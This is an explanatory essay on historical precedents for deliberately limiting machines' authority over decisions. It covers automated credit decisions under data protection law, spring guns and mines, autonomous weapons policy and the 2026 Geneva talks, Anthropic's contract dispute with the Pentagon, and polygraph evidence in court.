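# Historical precedents for deliberately limiting automated authority over decisions

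## What it means to limit a machine's authority over a decision

Automation means that a device or system carries out, on its own, a function that a person used to carry out. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of design standards from the US aviation regulator, contains nearly the same definition. Some of these functions are decisions. Computers screen job applicants, sort hospital patients by urgency, refuse credit and place most of the orders on stock markets. Whenever a machine takes part in a decision, someone has to work out how much of it the machine may settle alone. People usually settle this by habit or cost, but occasionally a legislature, a court, a group of treaty states, a standards body or an exchange has written a boundary rule, which fixes which part of a decision a machine may settle and which part a person must settle.

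A machine has authority over a decision to the extent that its output takes effect without a person choosing that it should. A very simple program can therefore have a great deal of authority, and a brilliant one has none if anyone may ignore its advice. Britain's rules on automated decisions can cover a system that uses no artificial intelligence, according to *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the country's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office.

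### From supplying information to deciding

A bank's computer can take part in a loan decision in four ways. It can supply information, such as the applicant's repayment record, and leave the judgment entirely to an employee. It can recommend a decision by calculating a score from the record and printing "refuse" beside it, but the employee still has to choose. It can decide subject to human control, so that the refusal goes out unless an employee stops it, or stands unless an employee later reverses it. Or it can make a final decision that nobody at the bank has the power to change.

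Engineers use finer scales. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offered designers a framework for choosing which functions of a system to automate and how far. It took the view that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing them. The coarser division is mostly enough for questions of authority, since what matters to the applicant is whether anyone could have stopped the refusal.

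A person who can intervene in an automated decision is commonly called a "human in the loop". *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines this as an individual involved in a single, particular decision made in conjunction with an algorithm. Other writers also use "on the loop" for a human who oversees the process and "off the loop" for a process with no human involvement or oversight. If software rejects job candidates based on their résumés and nobody looks at the results, humans are off the loop. If a recruiter can change or approve an individual rejection, the recruiter is in the loop. The definition sets no standard of competence, so a recruiter who rubber-stamps every rejection without reading it is still in the loop.

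Whether a human is in the loop depends on how the task is defined. Crootof and colleagues use the lift as an example. If the task is to move the car between floors, no human has been in the loop since the lift operators left. If the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger makes nearly all of the decision and the machine only carries it out. A rule limiting a machine's authority therefore has to specify the decision as well as who makes it, and if it describes the decision badly, it can fail to cover the part that matters.

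Systems with a human in the loop also differ in how much the human can do. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three arrangements using a mathematical model in which the machine sends queries to a human, and illustrates them with a route planner. In the first, the planner shows one route to accept or reject, so the driver can stop the process but has no influence on the route itself. In the second, the planner shows several routes and the process ends when the driver picks one, so the driver makes the final choice. The third involves the driver most, with the driver and the planner going back and forth on details from where and when to travel to the number of stops.

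The distinction between recommending and deciding is the hardest to maintain. In Germany, a lender refused an applicant a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about them. SCHUFA argued that it only passed on information and that its business customers made the decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the European Union's highest court, the CJEU, disagreed. Because the referring German court had found that banks refused almost all applicants with an insufficient score, the CJEU treated the score itself as the decision. Otherwise, it reasoned, the applicant would have no way to get an explanation. The agency would not owe one because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give one because it generally did not know how the score was produced.

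The result depends on a finding of fact about how banks behave, as a commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out. If loan officers often lent to people with low scores, the same score would presumably count as advice.

It is also a mistake to treat every automatic result as a machine's decision. A shop that accepts only certain payment cards has made its decision in advance, and the card reader applies it. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives this example and requires at least some evaluation or analysis of personal information before a result counts as a machine's decision. By that standard, a bank's computer makes a decision when it judges from someone's past payments that the person is a poor risk, but not when it rejects cards the bank does not take.

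### Six forms of boundary rule

Suppose a bank's computer scores each loan application from 0 to 100 and, unless a boundary rule limits it, refuses everyone below 40. If an applicant scores 31, the form of boundary rule determines who can refuse the loan.

A **reserved decision** is one that only a human may make, often a human who holds a particular office or belongs to a particular profession. If the law reserves refusals to a licensed credit officer, only the officer can refuse an applicant who scores 31. The officer must make that decision personally and may disregard the score. Medical prescribing already works this way, since only certain professionals may write a prescription. As Crootof and colleagues observe, when software recommends a drug, a person still has to prescribe it.

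An **approval rule** leaves more of the work to the computer, which may propose or prepare an action that takes effect only after a human approves it. The computer drafts the refusal letter, but a clerk must release it, so neither can refuse alone. The clerk's position is weaker than the credit officer's, though, because the computer has already worked out the case and it is easiest to agree. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act contained a stricter version of this rule for biometric identification, requiring two people to confirm a match before anyone acted on it.

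Under a **review right**, the machine may decide first, and the person affected may then have a human reconsider the decision. The applicant with 31 points receives a refusal that takes effect immediately. An employee reconsiders the case, and can grant the loan, only if the applicant objects. Britain's current data protection law, the amended *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the UK GDPR, provides this right. When an organisation makes a significant decision about someone by solely automated means, with no meaningful human involvement, it must inform the person and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

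The main difference from an approval rule is that this protection depends on the person who was turned down taking action. The ICO considers human involvement meaningful only if it comes before the organisation applies the decision, and if the reviewer has the authority to change the decision and considers the relevant data. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because some decisions would go out unexamined. A reviewer who steps in only after a complaint may correct the refusal, but the original decision was still solely automated.

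Legislators can combine forms of limit. Article 22 of the EU's version of the regulation prohibits, in principle, solely automated decisions that significantly affect a person, but allows them in some circumstances with a right to review. Britain moved away from that starting point on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as one from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

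An **evidence limit** restricts how a decision-maker may use the machine's output. In the mild version, the output may inform a decision but may not settle it. In the strict version, the decision-maker may not see the output at all. At the bank, the mild version lets an officer read the score of 31 but requires other grounds to refuse, while the strict version keeps the score out of the file. In both versions, any refusal is made by a human. The Wisconsin Supreme Court adopted the mild version in *State v. Loomis* (2016), describing a program that scores defendants' risk as "merely one tool available to a court" at sentencing. The mild version is also the easiest to follow on paper while letting the output settle the decision in practice. The banks in the *OQ* case were formally free to weigh the score against everything else, but they almost never lent when it was too low.

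An **automatic halt** is a preset threshold at which an automated process must stop so that people can take over. Suppose the bank's computer normally refuses one applicant in eight, and must stop if it refuses more than one in three within an hour. Until then, it can refuse the applicant with 31 points without anyone examining the case, because the limit applies to the behaviour of the whole system. Once the computer passes the threshold, only employees can refuse the applicant. Financial markets use such thresholds to stop trading when algorithms behave unusually.

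**Machine precedence** is the reverse case, in which the machine's instruction or action prevails over the human's when they conflict. If the computer refuses a loan at 31, a branch manager who knows the applicant and wants to lend cannot. The bank might want this because managers favour friends, or lend too freely near the end of a quarter. In 2023 Crootof and colleagues knew of no law that banned humans from the loop outright, though they cited a proposal for such bans and pointed to mandatory sentencing laws as an older attempt to curb human discretion by formula. Machine precedence is less drastic than a ban, because the manager can still talk to the applicant and enter the data, and is overruled only when the two disagree. Real examples can be found in rules for trains and aircraft.

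### Which limits count as precedents

A limit counts as a precedent here if it was explicit, it concerned authority over a decision, and an institution upheld it.

Requiring a limit to be explicit excludes many cases in which people enter or leave a process without anyone having stated who ought to decide. A carmaker has a reason to hand control back to the driver just before a crash, because the driver is then more likely to be liable. A trading firm has a reason to remove people, because they are slow. Crootof and colleagues treat both as part of the law of the human in the loop, and they are right to for their purpose, since both liability rules and the absence of rules shape what companies build. The prescription rule meets the requirement, if a little awkwardly, because it explicitly reserves an act for certain people. But its drafters may not have had machines in mind, so it is weaker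 evidence of a deliberate limit on machines.

An institution must have upheld the limit, which excludes proposals, campaign demands and statements of principle that no one applied. The institution need not be a court. An exchange that stops trading at its own threshold upholds a boundary rule, and so does an army that follows its own procedure. Article 22 of the EU regulation clearly qualifies because the CJEU held that its prohibition applies whether or not the person affected invokes it.

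The remaining condition, authority over a decision, rules out most of the examples cited as evidence that societies can restrain technology. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists called for a pause on some experiments that spliced genes from different organisms. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists many other cases of restraint, including the Tokugawa shogunate's 250-year ban on firearms, the radiological weapons that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned, and most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. These are serious precedents for deciding whether anyone should develop or use a technology at all. But the gene-splicing pause, for example, did not divide a decision between a person and a machine, because no machine was making one.

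A law that forbids credit-scoring software removes the machine from the bank, and a law that demands more accurate scores improves it, but neither assigns the power to refuse a loan. A strict evidence limit can look like a ban because it completely excludes the score from the decision about the applicant, but it applies only to that decision. The bank may still own the software and use it for something else, such as forecasting its losses.

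### Reasons for the limits, and a bias in the record

People who defend such limits usually make one or more of five arguments. The simplest is that a person who knows the circumstances may catch a mistake that an automated process would otherwise repeat across thousands of cases. The second is that accountability requires someone who had the power to decide and can answer for the result. The third concerns dignity; on one view, a machine that judges a person on a serious matter treats that person as an object. The fourth is that legitimacy depends partly on reasons, which a human can give and which the people affected may need before they accept or contest a decision. Finally, a machine can make an irreversible mistake before anyone can notice, so defenders sometimes want a human involved because humans are slower.

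These considerations favour different forms of limit. A right to have a decision reviewed is little help against an irreversible act, because the review comes afterwards. An automatic halt protects a market from a runaway program but does nothing for the dignity of an applicant whom a bank's computer refuses. Rules that give a machine precedence over people also rest on a fear of error, in this case human error. Crootof and colleagues include less noble motives for human involvement, such as preserving jobs and having someone to blame. Even when there is a good reason for a human check, the check may work poorly, a problem that researchers have studied since 1983.

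Boundary rules that were written into a treaty or statute and survived are easy to find, but a hospital's internal rule that a doctor must confirm every automated result may have lapsed without trace when the department got busy. Verfassungsblog's essay describes a related bias in the opposite direction, in which technologies that nobody built end up as footnotes, so historians probably undercount restraint. They are more likely to overestimate how long boundary rules last, because the lapsed ones are missing from the count. If a bank kept its approval rule on paper but its clerks stopped reading the letters, the rule would still appear to outsiders to have held. The British change of 2026 is unusually well documented, since Parliament loosened the rule by statute and the old and new wording are both on file.

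## Weapons that fire without a person: spring guns, mines and autonomous weapons, 1827 to 2026

A spring gun is a loaded firearm fixed in place with a wire tied to its trigger, so that it shoots whoever walks into the wire. English landowners in the early nineteenth century set them in woods and gardens against poachers and thieves. The owner chooses where the gun points but is usually asleep or elsewhere when it fires, so nobody decides whether to shoot a particular person. Judges and legislators therefore had to settle what a device may do in its owner's absence long before computers existed. Diplomats in Geneva were still debating a version of this question in November 2026.

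### Spring guns

In *Ilott v Wilkes* (1820), a man went into a wood in the daytime to gather nuts, although he knew that the owner had set spring guns there. He trod on a wire and a gun wounded him. The Court of King's Bench refused him damages because he had known of the danger and accepted it by going in, even though he did not know where the guns were. After this ruling, a landowner who posted clear warnings faced little risk of losing a lawsuit.

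In 1827 Parliament made it a crime to set a spring gun, man trap or similar device with intent to kill or seriously injure a trespasser, even if the device injured no one. The law exempted devices that a householder set inside a dwelling between sunset and sunrise to protect it. Parliament kept both the offence and the exception when it rewrote the law on violent crime in 1861.

*Bird v Holbrook* (1828) came to court after the Act, but the judges had to apply older principles because the shooting happened before it. Holbrook grew valuable tulips in a walled garden away from his house. After thieves took some, he set a spring gun and put up no notice. One afternoon Bird, who was nineteen, climbed the wall to fetch a neighbour's peahen that had strayed into the garden, and the gun shot him in the knee. The Court of Common Pleas found for Bird, mainly because Holbrook had given no warning. One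 judge, Burrough, added the more general reason that nobody may do indirectly what the law forbids them to do directly. He said that if Holbrook had been in the garden, he could not lawfully even have arrested Bird.

The best-known modern case, *Katko v Briney* (1971), applied the same idea to an actual thief. Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse in Iowa that intruders had repeatedly broken into. In 1967 they tied a shotgun to a bed and wired its trigger to the bedroom door, aiming it at an intruder's legs at Bertha's suggestion. Marvin Katko, who had come to steal old bottles and jars, opened the door and lost much of one leg. A jury awarded him $30,000, a third of it to punish the Brineys. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld the award, holding that an owner may use such a device only against someone the owner could lawfully have injured in the same way if present.

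Under a strict reading of this principle, it makes no difference whether a person or a machine fires the gun. The Brineys were at fault for using deadly force to protect some jars, and would have been equally at fault if one of them had sat on the bed and pulled the trigger. By the same reasoning, a trap that shot a murderous intruder would be lawful. The exception in the 1827 Act fits this reading, because the law of the time gave householders the most freedom to use force against people who broke in at night.

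But the owner has to set the gun before knowing who will come. If Holbrook had been there in person, he would have seen a young man chasing a bird, whereas the wire fired the gun at Bird just as it would have at a burglar. A principle that is neutral about machines is therefore severe on any machine that treats everyone alike, unless the owner would be entitled to shoot everyone who might set it off.

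The Supreme Court of California went further in *People v Ceballos* (1974), where a pistol rigged to a garage door had shot a sixteen-year-old in the face. It upheld the owner's conviction for assault and refused to excuse owners from criminal liability on the ground that they could lawfully have fired in person. The court reasoned that someone on the spot may realise that deadly force is unnecessary, whereas mechanical devices are "without mercy or discretion" and could shoot a child or a firefighter who came through the door.

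The cases contain two arguments: that the force was excessive, which would apply even if a person had fired, and that nobody exercised judgment at the moment of firing, which is an objection to the machine itself. A better device could weaken only the second argument. If a gun could reliably recognise a firefighter, much of the Californian court's concern about indiscriminate danger would no longer apply, but using the gun to protect jars would still be wrong. It is much less clear whether such a gun would also resolve the court's concern about mercy, and much of the modern dispute over autonomous weapons is about that question.

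### Sea mines and the one-hour rule

Both navies in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905 heavily used contact mines, which explode when a ship's hull touches them. Many mines broke loose and drifted. At the Hague peace conference of 1907, neutral China reported that drifting mines had killed hundreds of its people. The conference's eighth convention forbade states to lay unanchored contact mines unless the mines became harmless within an hour after the person laying them lost control of them. Anchored mines had to become harmless as soon as they broke from their moorings.

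The drafters limited how long a mine could remain dangerous with nobody in control of it. They did not require mines to distinguish a warship from a fishing boat, which no engineer of the time could have made them do. The time limit is close to an automatic halt, except that no person takes over when the hour is up. It also shows that negotiators tied the lawfulness of a weapon to human control more than a century before the current talks, and that they accepted a short gap in that control.

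The convention had major gaps. It banned laying mines off an enemy's coast only when the sole purpose was to intercept commercial shipping, so a navy that also had another purpose could lay them. It set no deadline for governments to convert mines that did not yet meet its technical rules, requiring only that they do so "as soon as possible". It applied in a war only if every belligerent had joined it. Russia had not signed, so the convention was not binding under its own terms in the First World War.

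Germany began mining the sea off eastern England within a day of Britain's entry into the war. Britain protested, declared the whole North Sea a military area in November 1914 and laid minefields of its own. In 1918 the British and American navies laid about 70,000 mines between Orkney and Norway. These mines were anchored, which the convention allowed in the open sea, so the barrage did not break the one-hour rule. Navies generally preferred anchored mines because they stay where their own captains expect them, so the rule mostly forbade weapons that navies had limited use for. The companion rule, on mines that broke loose, applied more often and worked less well. Storms tore many mines from their moorings, and live ones washed up on neutral coasts.

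### Landmines and the victim's trigger

Later rules for land mines also limited the weapon's working life, and added a permitted failure rate. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty, has separate protocols for different kinds of weapon. Under its amended mines protocol of 1996, no more than one in ten anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy itself within 30 days. A backup mechanism, typically a battery that runs down, must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. Mines that soldiers lay by hand may last indefinitely if the army fences, marks and guards the area.

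Many governments and campaigners thought this far too weak. Because the CCW works by consensus, they negotiated a separate treaty, which was signed in Ottawa in December 1997. It bans all anti-personnel mines, which it defines as mines set off by the presence, proximity or contact of a person. A mine that a soldier fires by remote control falls outside the definition. The Claymore, a small directional mine that throws steel balls, is thus lawful when a soldier watches the path and presses the switch, but unlawful if the soldier rigs it to a tripwire and leaves.

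This rule draws an unusually clear boundary by reserving the decision to fire for a person. It cannot be about excessive force, because the steel balls and the wounds are identical in both cases. It also sets no standard for how well that person must decide, so a soldier who presses the switch at every noise complies with the treaty as fully as a careful one.

More than 160 states joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but the United States, Russia and China never did. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving it, saying that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown sharply and that their armies needed the freedom to use any effective means of defence. Finland announced in April that it would leave too, citing Russia, which has used these mines on a large scale in Ukraine. The first withdrawals,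 by the three Baltic states, took effect on 27 December 2025, followed by Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not allow suspension and postpones any withdrawal by a state at war until the fighting ends. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty.

These governments argued that the rule put them at too great a disadvantage against a neighbour it did not bind. None argued that a pressure plate is a good way to decide whom to kill. The distinction between mines set off by the victim and mines set off by an operator had been clear and workable for a quarter of a century, but states that expected an invasion gave up the rule anyway.

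### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

A tripwire weapon fires when something pulls the wire, while newer weapons use sensors and software to search an area for objects matching a description and then attack them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, points out in a 2026 paper on AI in warfare that some older systems can already select and engage targets under defined conditions without a person pulling the trigger for each shot. These include the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Aegis combat system, the Army's Patriot missiles, and loitering munitions like the Harpy, which circle until they find a target. The group worries that machine learning is extending this ability from air defence, where the software followed fixed rules that engineers could trace, to cities and ground combat.

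The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. It is an internal policy, not a statute, and it requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, who reads the phrase as requiring broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it. Under this reading, a commander who has assessed the area and decided to launch has exercised judgment, and the weapon can then find and strike its targets with no human judgment at the moment of firing.

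Campaigners use a different standard, meaningful human control, which the British group Article 36 put forward in 2013. Definitions vary, but at their core a person must understand what the weapon will do in its actual surroundings and be able to direct or stop it. Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to destroy radars over a wide area for six hours. The directive mainly concerns the decision to use a weapon, so the decision to send it may be enough human judgment. The campaigners' standard applies until the weapon strikes, so it depends on whether the commander can foresee what will be in the area in the fifth hour and whether anyone can call the weapon back. The campaigners' phrase is also vague, since people can disagree about how much understanding makes control meaningful.

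The directive also normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before forces use it, though the deputy secretary of defence may waive this review for an urgent military need. According to Basumallik and colleagues, Congress has added reporting duties year by year. The department must explain changes to the directive, report annually on the autonomous weapons it approves and, under the defence act for fiscal year 2026, notify the relevant committees of any waiver, and the reason for it, within 30 days. These duties don't let Congress stop a weapon, but they make it harder for the rule to lapse without anyone outside the Pentagon noticing.

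A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the secretary of defence to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year as AI advances. The 2023 text was still in force in July 2026, when Basumallik and colleagues described it. Congress was meanwhile drafting its own instructions for the 2027 defence act. The House version would require procedures to identify the human commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. The Senate version was much more detailed and would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, but it did not specify whether the waiver would survive.

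### The talks in Geneva, 2013 to 2026

The parties to the CCW decided in 2013 to discuss lethal autonomous weapons. They held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2021 the parties told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (GGE on LAWS, 2022). In 2023, a decade after agreeing to discuss the weapons, they told it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", in wording that the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties (2025) repeats.

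The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that delegates revised from session to session, gives a working description of a lethal autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Earlier that year, Belgium had warned against a "consensus spree" in which delegates keep deleting paragraphs until everyone can agree, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF).

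Support for a treaty grew in these years. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025). By August 2026 the figure was over 70, including 66 parties to the CCW (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Halfway through the review conference in November, the coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. This last count used a looser criterion than the first two, and all three come from a campaign, but accounts of the conference agree that most governments wanted binding rules.

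They could not get them by a vote, because the CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus and a single state can block any decision, including one about procedure. Russia had already used this power at the 2024 annual meeting, which had to proceed informally because Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only with restrictions on observers (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The 2025 meeting used a shortened format and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring project.

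The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed to start negotiating a binding protocol. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations, and the International Committee of the Red Cross wanted binding rules within a year.

Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, and that delegates continued informally to get around its veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. According to two EU diplomats cited by Stanciuc, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts.

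The drafts from the final night show how a consensus rule can weaken a text. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed them for a newsletter published by Lex International, which favours a treaty. On Friday afternoon the proposal was to negotiate a "framework protocol". This became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably be a protocol, and then the same instrument with no presumption that it would be a protocol. At about two in the morning the proposal on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The presiding officials announced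 agreement at 4:30 am on Saturday 21 November.

Under the mandate states adopted, the expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide whether it is binding only after the drafting is finished, Jurist reported the next day. The mandate is a small advance because the group's work has moved from possible measures in 2021 to elements of an instrument in 2023 and now to the instrument itself. Swiss diplomats, who presided, called the mandate a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding law. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, acknowledged that the glass could be seen as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

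Russia and the United States would probably have rejected a treaty even without the consensus rule, but the rule stopped the states that wanted one from agreeing on it, at least in this forum. Løvold concludes that those states will have to go elsewhere, as the opponents of landmines did in 1997. The record of the Ottawa treaty suggests that they could write a clear rule quickly without the major military powers, but that some of the states next to those powers might later decide the rule was too risky to keep.

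### The case against a binding rule, and the replies

Opponents of the treaty argue partly from law and partly from military need. Russia contends that the existing laws of war already govern these weapons, and the United States prefers voluntary norms. Supporters answer that nobody designed the laws of war for automated targeting. Both claims can be right, because the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians applies whatever the weapon but does not specify who or what must distinguish them.

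The most familiar military argument for letting weapons fire without human approval is speed. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, and the ship could be sunk if a sailor had to approve each shot. Almost everyone in the debate accepts this, so proposals usually exempt systems that defend against fast attacks. But military planners also want to observe, decide and act faster than the enemy when attacking, which the exemption doesn't cover. ARI concedes that AI-assisted forces gain a real advantage there, but argues that an operator who supervises faster and faster decisions ends up rubber-stamping them, partly through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

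ARI considers lost communications the strongest case for autonomy. An enemy will try to jam the link between a drone and its operator, and a drone that needs permission to fire becomes useless once the link fails. But jamming also prevents the operator from recalling a drone that picks the wrong target. The group observes that the arguments for and against full autonomy rest on the same facts. That seems right, so more facts about jamming won't settle the matter. Someone has to decide whether a drone that returns without firing is worse than one that fires at the wrong target when nobody can stop it.

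Supporters of autonomy also expect it to improve accuracy, because software does not get tired or frightened and can search more data than any team of analysts. ARI cites the Pentagon's Project Maven, which uses machine learning to find objects in drone footage, as the clearest case in which automation reduced human error. In that role, however, the software proposes targets and people decide what to do with them. ARI counters that a trained model can fail badly in surroundings unlike its training data. A model trained on aerial images of Houston may do poorly over Germany or Russia and give wrong answers with full confidence.

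This part of the dispute is empirical, and resolving it would require error rates from real combat. If the machines turned out to be more accurate, that would weaken the Californian court's argument about indiscriminate traps. ARI's case also depends on how often the machine is right, so it would become weaker as the technology improved. Greater accuracy would do less to weaken the view of campaigners who want to prohibit all autonomous weapons that target people, because their objection does not depend on error rates.

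The remaining objection, and the one the mine withdrawals support, is that rivals will not comply. Compliance is also hard to verify. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare AI with nuclear weapons, which inspectors can check by physical measurement. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same on the outside. Nobody has an equivalent test for AI software. Two drones that look identical may differ only in whether the program waits for an operator, and a technician could presumably change that after the inspector has left.

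One reply is that some limits are worth keeping even if the other side ignores them, and ARI rests its whole case on this argument. Enemies can poison training data or feed a system misleading inputs, so an army that relies on unsupervised targeting gives its opponent something to attack. Fujimoto and Benz discuss confidence-building measures as a more modest step while verification is immature. Governments would share information about their systems without agreeing to limits. These replies work best against careless autonomy. They are much weaker when a rival's autonomous weapons work well, and a government that expects such a rival will probably reason as Finland and Poland did.

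### Proposals in Congress

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the most detailed American proposal, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), on 8 June 2026. The bill went to the Armed Services Committee and had not become law by early December. It would put much of Directive 3000.09's policy into statute, in stronger language. For every engagement or class of engagements, the department would have to designate a commander who is accountable however much AI contributed and exercises "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force".

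The words "or class of engagements" mean that a human need not approve each target. The bill requires a human to set limits in advance, so that the weapon completes its attacks within a set time and area and against a set group of targets, and breaks off if it cannot. The Hague drafters of 1907 had limited only the time. The weapon may not widen its own limits without explicit human authorisation. The department would also have to keep records of targeting data, decision logic and operators' actions in enough detail for a later review. An officer could still release a weapon to search for targets for several hours under these rules, provided that the officer chose the hours, the place and the targets.

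The bill's strictest clause would bar an unmanned weapon that has lost communications from selecting and attacking any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The Pentagon's 2012 directive contained a similar rule, but only for semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only targets a person has chosen. The bill would extend the rule to autonomous weapons, giving up the advantage that ARI regards as the best argument for autonomy.

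The bill's definition is also broader than the Geneva draft's. It covers weapons that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further intervention, where the Geneva draft says "and", so a weapon that performs only one of the three functions on its own would count. The bill expressly includes weapons that a human supervises and can override, so adding a stop button would not exempt a weapon.

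ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for operational commanders and exclusions for time-critical defensive systems. The purpose is to make human participation the default and full autonomy an exception that someone has to justify. Testers can measure a minimum time, but not whether human involvement is "appropriate" or "meaningful". However, an operator who spent exactly five seconds on each target could approve 720 an hour and still comply. ARI describes its proposal as a floor, and a five-second minimum cannot really be more than that, because it guarantees the operator time to think but not any information to base a decision on.

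### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers, like legislatures and treaty conferences, can write boundary rules. In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, tried to keep one in its contract with the Pentagon. Anthropic had signed the $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

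This chronology comes from the later court opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company accept such language by 27 February. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

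The demand for "any lawful use" would have made the prohibition on autonomous warfare pointless, because no US statute bans autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09 allows them with approval. The two sides therefore disagreed about who should set the limit as well as what it should be. The Pentagon's position is partly reasonable, because elected governments normally decide how their armies fight, and a general could hardly plan around each supplier's terms of service. Anthropic's position was that it could decline to sell its product for a purpose it thought dangerous, which is also ordinary for a company. The designation went beyond ending the contract by restricting other defence contractors' use of Claude in their Pentagon work.

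Anthropic filed challenges in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising the Pentagon's views on the use of AI. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation, which was made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The vote was two to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing functions that the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press).

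The majority based its reasoning on the reliability of a supplier. It did not decide whether a person must choose a weapon's targets, and it left Directive 3000.09 unchanged. After the ruling, a contract seems a weak way to maintain a boundary rule when a government customer can exclude the supplier for insisting on it. The September ruling allowed the Pentagon to continue removing Claude from its systems, and Anthropic said it was considering all options, including further review.

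## Lie detectors, sentencing formulas and risk scores in court, 1923 to 2026

Unlike a mine, which acts directly on its victim, a machine used in court produces output for a judge or jury, who then decide. American courts have therefore relied mostly on limits on evidence, and for a century they have been working out how much of that output judges and juries can be shown without simply adopting it.

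### The polygraph and the jury

A polygraph records bodily processes, usually blood pressure, breathing and sweating, while an examiner asks questions. Some questions concern the matter under investigation, some are neutral, and some "control" questions ask about wrongdoing in general. The machine measures arousal, and the examiner compares the reactions and infers whether the person is lying. But according to *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by the US National Research Council, truthful people whom others believe to be guilty may react much as liars would.

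The leading early case is the D.C. Circuit's *Frye v. United States* (1923). James Frye, on trial for murder, had taken a forerunner of the polygraph test that tracked only systolic blood pressure. *Frye's Backstory* (2014) identifies its inventor as the psychologist William Moulton Marston. The trial judge refused to let the scientist who had run the test testify as an expert, then rejected the defense's proposal to run a new test in front of the jury. The appeals court upheld the conviction, ruling that a scientific technique must have gained "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs" and that physiologists and psychologists had not yet accepted this one.

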